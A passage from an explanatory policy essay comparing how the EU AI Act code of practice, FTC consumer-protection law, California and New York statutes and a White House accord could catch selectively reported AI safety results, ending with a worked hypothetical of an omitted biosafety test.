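This comes much closer than California's summaries to giving readers what they would need to reconstruct a score. The main gap is in checking claims that a model improved on its predecessor. In the code, "model versions" means versions of the same model, so the report may not include the previous model's score. The AI Office could find that score in the earlier model's report if the company used the same test for both.

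Five samples can show the AI Office what kind of questions a test contains, but they are a poor check on the scoring. If the grader is wrong about 10% of the items, five random items will include a grading mistake only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the company draws them itself, and the code doesn't specify a way to confirm that the draw was random.

Companies must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they searched early and couldn't find any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. For the second exception to apply, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

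This is a stricter form of the argument Google made about Gemini 3.6 Flash. The code's definition of loss of control includes risks from models that build or improve AI on their own, and 3.6 Flash scored much higher than 3.1 Pro on a machine-learning engineering benchmark. If that benchmark counts as relevant to loss of control, 3.6 Flash couldn't have qualified for the exception by comparison with 3.1 Pro.

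The public is entitled to much less. A company must publish a summary of its model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, which is less than many system cards already contain.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu). With access to a model, the Commission can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's. Under the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

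### Safety claims as consumer claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading safety claims under a much older law that doesn't mention AI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. The subpoenas are part of an investigation that began in the summer of 2026.

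On 14 October, the FTC sent major AI companies demands for documents. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies have received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

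Brinsa (2026) explains the two legal tests the FTC could apply in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*. A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something important in a way likely to mislead a reasonable person. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

In deception cases, the FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A claim can therefore be unlawful even if it later proves true, as when a company advertises its new model as safer without having tested it and outsiders later find that it is safer. This rule is useful when tests are unpublished, because the FTC can ask to see the company's evidence and doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

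The evidence needed would depend on the claim. A fall in violations from 12 to 8 on 200 prompts might support "slightly fewer violations on one test", but it is weak evidence for "safer". The broader claim would be even harder to defend if the company knew of a worse result on a similar test.

Few consumers read system cards, so the FTC might have trouble showing that a sentence deep in one misled them. The same sentence would be easier to challenge in an advertisement or a sales presentation. By requesting marketing materials along with documents about safeguards, the agency can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

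The FTC also plans to ask METR for information, according to Brinsa. It might obtain details that evaluators couldn't publish. But an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC didn't say when it confirmed the inquiry whether it was building a case about deception, unfairness or both.

A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, Curi also reports. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit concerns a consumer product, but a ruling could affect how carefully companies word safety claims elsewhere.

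### Auditors by the end of the year

The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls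 and reviews by company boards are due in January.

It is unclear what the companies must let the auditors see, or whether the auditors may publish anything. To check whether a system card reports results selectively, an auditor would need the raw test results as well as the card and the company's written procedures. The companies also choose their own auditors, whereas the EU's code requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the company they assess.

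Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation.

### One omitted result under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer runs two internal tests on biological weapons, each with 1,000 prompts. Violations fall from 6% with the old model to 4% with the new one on single questions, but rise from 5% to 12% in long conversations. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The developer reports only the first test in its system card and writes, "The new model is safer than its predecessor on biological risks." It sells the model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's code.

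| Rules | How an authority could learn of the second test | What it could do | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | From an employee, or through a lawsuit | The attorney general could seek up to $1 million | The card, including the misleading sentence |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | In the same ways, unless the new office requires a full list of tests | The attorney general could seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | The card |
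| EU code and AI Act | From the model report, which must include both results and samples from both tests | The AI Office could ask for more samples, and the Commission could test the model, fine the developer or order a recall | The card and perhaps a high-level summary |
| Consumer-protection law | By demanding documents or testimony | The FTC could bring a deception case | The card, until the FTC makes its case public |
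| White House accord | From the outside auditor, if the auditor has access to the results and reports them | Nothing under the accord itself | Unclear |

Only the EU's code requires the developer to hand over the second result without being asked. Even then, the AI Office might judge the risk acceptable, for instance because filters block most of the dangerous conversations. The code is about managing risk, not correcting system cards, so European officials could know that the sentence was misleading while readers still believed it.

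In the US, the problem would be the sentence itself. The developer knew that the model had become worse in long conversations, so it would be hard to argue that "safer on biological risks" was a reasonable claim. The developer would have a better defence if it had written, "Violations fell from 6% to 4% on our test of single questions." That is accurate, and a court might not consider it misleading, although readers still wouldn't know about the second test.

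Which laws apply also depends on what the tests were about. If both tests were about self-harm, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not apply to the system card's claim. The EU's code would cover the tests only if self-harm counted as a systemic risk for this model. But a consumer-protection case might be easier, because ordinary users could show that they had relied on the claim.
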